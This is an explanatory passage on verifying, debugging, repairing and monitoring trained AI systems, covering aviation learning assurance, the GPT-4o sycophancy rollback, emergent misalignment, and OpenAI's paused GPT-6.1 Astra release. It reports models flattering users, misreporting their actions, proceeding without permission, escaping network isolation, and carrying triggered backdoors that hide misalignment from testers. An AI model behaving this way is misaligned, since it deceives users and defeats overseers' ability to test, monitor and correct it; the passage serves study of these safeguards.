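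Two neurons are enough to show the method. Let the output be y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and let the claim be that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each ReLU gives at most 1, so adding the two bounds shows only that y is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim. The verifier then splits the range. If x is 0 or more, the second ReLU gives 0, so y is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first gives 0, and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many values of x in the range, so the claim holds.

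Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could require about 10¹⁵ cases. Better estimates make it unnecessary to split many of these neurons into separate cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winning program combined fast estimates on graphics processors with this kind of splitting. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in the previous competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, but the organisers still describe network verification as an open problem.

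The competition's problems range from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each to VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights. For the large image networks, the claims concern small changes to particular pictures, so a proof about one picture of a 7 doesn't cover another. Verifiers often treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a borderline result can change with the software that runs the network. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules after finding that the old ones could accept both a proof of a claim and a counterexample to it.

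Language models are much larger, which is one obstacle. Another is stating the claim precisely. "No pixel changes by more than 2 per cent" is a condition on numbers, but nobody has written an equivalent for "the answer doesn't help with a cyberattack".

### Aviation's replacement for tracing code

Aviation has made the fullest attempt to turn such substitutes into a standard. For conventional software, engineers link each requirement for the aircraft to more detailed requirements, and then to lines of code and tests. They can trace a requirement such as "warn the crew below 500 feet" to the comparison in the code that implements it. They can also trace a line of code back to its requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for.

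A network that finds runways in camera images has no line of code specifically for finding them in the rain. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, says the problem is that people can't directly understand the design a machine has learned or trace it to what the system is for. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, labelling them might help engineers trace part of the design to its purpose. They would still have to show which neurons together find a runway in the rain, and that the others never interfere.

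The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to provide what it calls learning assurance. They must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and copes with new and slightly altered inputs. In EASA's 2026 account of its approach, a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main demands, which roughly match older practices:

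| Conventional software | Learning assurance |
|---|---|
| Trace each requirement to code | Trace each version of the model to its data and training run |
| Review the source code | Check that the data is accurate, complete and typical of the intended conditions |
| Reach every branch with tests | Measure performance on independent data and set a numerical limit on how far it may fall on new inputs |
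| Test the program on the aircraft's computer | Show that moving the model to the aircraft's computer hasn't made it worse |

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA and the company Daedalean added a second V for data and training, making a W. EASA regarded their joint report as a first major step towards defining learning assurance.

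The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers make a model and too little on the finished model. In experiments, D'Amour and colleagues found that the same procedure can produce two models that behave differently, which supports this concern. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data covered all the valid inputs.

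It has already agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that one small network complies with existing rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who makes the decision. It does the job of a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can compare its answers with the algorithm's on as many flights as they like. A language model has no such reference for most of what people ask it.

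The first edition of the standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, applies only to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and stay fixed afterwards. It excludes aviation's two most critical safety levels, A and B. SAE's first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments, and the two bodies then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

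EASA hasn't finished its binding rules either. It published a first proposal in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to public comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that can operate without a person present.

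Learning assurance depends on a declared operational domain, such as daylight landings on paved runways. Engineers can then specify which conditions the data must represent and which are excluded. A general chatbot accepts any text, so its developers have no comparable boundary. A company could declare a narrow domain, such as questions about train times, but it would then have to test how reliably the chatbot refuses everything else.

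## Diagnosing, repairing and releasing a trained system

The aviation standard covers only models that stay fixed in service. Chatbot developers release new versions every few months, and each can have faults the last one didn't. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users excessively. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

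### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, its developers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

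As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer about a bad poem 2 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.8 points towards flattery. With all three changes, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points higher, so training pushes the model towards it. Testing the changes one at a time would miss this, because with only one change the honest answer still scores 1.2 points higher and the model stays honest.

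OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and staff had discussed the risk. The user trial was also a poor check because it partly counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery should do well in such a trial.

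The best warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced by early use and complaints that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the problem without changing the weights, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

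OpenAI doesn't say in either account why it went on to a full rollback, but the diagnosis suggests a reason. If several changes caused the fault together, there was no single change to remove. A corrected model would have been another new model, which OpenAI would have had to check with the same tests that had just missed the problem. The old version's faults were better known because it had already been in public use. Rolling back also meant losing whatever the update had improved.

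In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI mostly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Willison thought it lacked substance, but he compared the longer second account of the failure in the chatbot's personality to a good engineering report on a service failure.

In the second account, OpenAI also announced new procedures. Until then, the tests that could stop a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while OpenAI measured hallucination and deception mainly to track its progress. Now behavioural problems could stop a launch too, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. A sycophancy test would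 probably have caught the April fault, but testers' judgement matters more for the next fault, which may be one that nobody has written a test for.

### Finding a cause without a line of code

OpenAI called its explanation of the April fault an early assessment. To confirm it, developers could retrain the model without some of the changes. Each combination of changes needs its own training run and tests. Three changes have eight combinations, including all and none, and ten have 1,024. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI has since recommended running targeted experiments of roughly this kind after serious incidents.

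The search may have to include other models, because developers use one model to write training examples for another or to grade its answers. If the first model flatters people, the second may learn to do the same. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI therefore wants developers to be able to list every later use of a misaligned model and undo its effects.

Comparing the faulty version with the previous one is often quicker. Anthropic likens this to using a "diff" tool, which shows programmers the 50 lines an update changed so that they don't have to reread a million. A diff of two networks' weights would list nearly every weight, so researchers compare activations instead.

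*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a two-step version from earlier work at OpenAI. Researchers first pick out the autoencoder features whose activations differ most between the two models, then generate many answers to test which of these features affect the behaviour. The second step is necessary because most differences are harmless. A model that has just learned about recent events will have changed in thousands of ways unrelated to flattery. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

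Without an earlier version to compare, auditors have to look for the fault directly. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic tested how well they can do this. It trained a model to exploit errors in the reward system used to train chatbots, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate the model. Three teams found the hidden objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and probing conversations. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The test covered only one model with one planted fault, but it suggests that access to data and weights helps a great deal.

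Single neurons may be useful for the same job. In November 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported that neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models, although trained classifiers sometimes did better. A classifier has to learn from examples of the fault, so it suits developers who already know what they are looking for. OpenAI could have trained one on a few thousand flattering and honest answers, then used it to count flattering answers before the April release. Somebody who hadn't thought of flattery might have got the idea from a list of neurons that became more active after an update.

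Anthropic has also trained language models to answer questions in plain English about a model's activations, and tried them on models that fine-tuning had misaligned. The answers are easy to read but can be wrong, so auditors still have to check them by changing the activations or the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

### A small change that spread

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gave the clearest example of a narrow change with broad effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

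On eight questions the researchers picked out, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is a better guide to how far the change had spread.

Control models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself. Nor did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers were identical, so the misaligned model must have learned something from the context, perhaps that the assistant in the original data was harming someone who trusted it. A model trained to comply with harmful requests helped with more of them than the insecure-code model did, but was much less likely to volunteer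 hostile opinions.

In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was there. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger could have run thousands of tests and found no misalignment.

OpenAI researchers later compared the internals of GPT-4o before and after this kind of training and found features associated with a "toxic persona", a type of character that the model could play. Strengthening the most important of these features made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports similar features in Llama and Qwen.

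If this explanation is right, the spread is a case of the generalisation that Hinton and colleagues illustrated with apes and onions. Training had to make flawed code more likely, and it could do so by strengthening a pattern that also produces malicious advice and hostile opinions. The spread may also arise partly because chat training only suppresses the bad characters and any further training weakens that suppression. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on secure code would then have had the same effect.

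### Choosing a repair

The same OpenAI research found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the misaligned model's behaviour. This makes repair quick, but if so few examples can change a model that much, later training for some other purpose may undo the repair.

In a more encouraging study from August 2026, automated researchers (AI systems that run experiments themselves) mitigated all ten target failures. Mitigating a failure can mean making it rarer without eliminating it. Even if the ten were a fair sample of the faults models have, ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 74 per cent, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. The faults were also already known, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI first had to notice that it had a problem.

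Fine-tuning and retraining both change the whole model. Retraining with different data or rewards deals with the cause if the diagnosis is right, but every other behaviour then needs testing again. Editing weights with a method like ROME is narrower and would help little with sycophancy, because "don't flatter people" isn't a fact about a particular subject.

Developers could instead steer the model by subtracting a direction for flattery from its activations while it writes. This leaves the weights unchanged, and developers can adjust the strength of the steering or switch it off at any time. But the direction may also contribute to ordinary politeness or to comforting someone who is upset.

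A filter outside the model checks the model's answers and blocks the faulty ones. If faults are rare, most of the answers blocked by even an accurate filter can be good. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is faulty, and the filter blocks 95 per cent of faulty answers but also 1 per cent of good ones. Out of a million answers, it blocks 950 faulty ones and 9,990 good ones, and misses 50 faulty ones. More than nine in ten of the blocked answers are good. Developers can reduce these mistakes by sending the blocked answers to a second, slower check.

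| Repair | Precision | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling back | Removes the whole update | Loses the update's improvements | Lasts until a new update brings the fault back |
| Retraining with new data or rewards | Depends on the diagnosis | Can change any behaviour | Lasts for that version of the model |
| Fine-tuning | Depends on the examples | Can spread to unrelated subjects | Further training may undo it |
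| Editing weights | High for one fact in one form, poor for general behaviour | Can disturb related facts and earlier edits | Current methods fail badly after about 1,000 edits |
| Steering activations | As good as the direction | Affects everything else that uses the direction | Lasts only while developers apply it |
| Filtering outside the model | As good as the filter | Blocks some good answers and uses more computing | Can stay when the model changes, but needs new tests |

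These repairs can also work together, as OpenAI's new system prompt and rollback did in April 2025.

### Stopping a release

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, internal tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

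In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a conflict between wanting a model to stay within its authority and wanting it not to give up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. If training rewarded it for finishing hard tasks, it may have learned to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

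Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the root cause, keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. OpenAI is discarding only the last and cheapest part of the work. A new round of training could remove the overstepping but bring back the laziness, so the tests will have to measure both.

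The decision shows that behavioural tests can now stop a major launch, as OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o fault. It is weaker evidence that the tests are accurate, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved with the public. OpenAI also chose both the tests and the pass mark, and a company under more commercial pressure might have set a lower one.

### Monitoring before and after release

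A model can do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now divides a model's life into research, use by its own employees, and public use, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet know how far to trust the model, so it relies mostly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring what it does.

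The monitoring system reads the model's activations at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this takes extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored model uses. When a serious alert arrives, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

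On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got round its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection worked well, but the response was slow. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. This removes a technical delay, but somebody still has to give the order.

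Before returning another model to use after a pause, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers judged the ones it missed to be minor. Programmers do something similar when they keep a test for every bug they have fixed. The check is sensible, but if the developers designed the monitor with those incidents in mind, they would expect it to do well on them.

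### Making the case before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal, because models keep gaining new abilities as they improve, which makes the rigour of aviation safety cases hard to match.

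Under the proposal, someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report. Several senior managers then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. An unanswered high-priority alert stops it automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the later use of a model.

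A dissenter could usefully ask whether the safeguards can fail together. Suppose isolation, monitoring and the model's own good behaviour each fail once in 100 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But if all three fail for the same reason in one situation in 1,000, for example because the model recognises tests and hides its intentions, the combined rate is at least 1 in 1,000. Evidence about each safeguard alone, however extensive, would not reveal that combined rate.

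On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, including, at the first, that they could reliably monitor the model. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average error, so an average error of 2.30 gives a perplexity of 10, the same as choosing at random among ten tokens.

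Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because they split text into tokens differently. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1 in 100, its perplexity on that word is 100. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, although it predicted the word no better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that such comparisons are difficult, and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

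Most of these procedures have a close relative in ordinary software engineering:

| Software practice | Counterpart for a trained system | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | A document on behaviour, training data and rewards | They can conflict, and training produces a compromise that nobody chose |
| Code review | Review of the training data, and a safety case with a written dissent | Nobody can check the weights against the document |
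| Unit tests | Evaluations on a sample of inputs | They miss faults that nobody thought of, and a model may recognise them |
| Debugging | Retraining without some changes, comparing versions, inspecting neurons and features | Retraining is expensive, and a difference between versions may not be the cause |
| Patching | Fine-tuning, weight edits, steering or a new system prompt | The effects can spread, or hide the fault without removing it |
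| Regression tests | Replaying past incidents and comparing answers question by question | The next fault may not resemble the old ones |
| Version control and rollback | Saved copies of earlier models | Going back also gives up improvements |
| Staged release | Isolated research, then use by staff, volunteers and the public | A rare fault may appear only among millions of users |
| Logs and alerts | Monitors that read activations and actions | People may respond too slowly |
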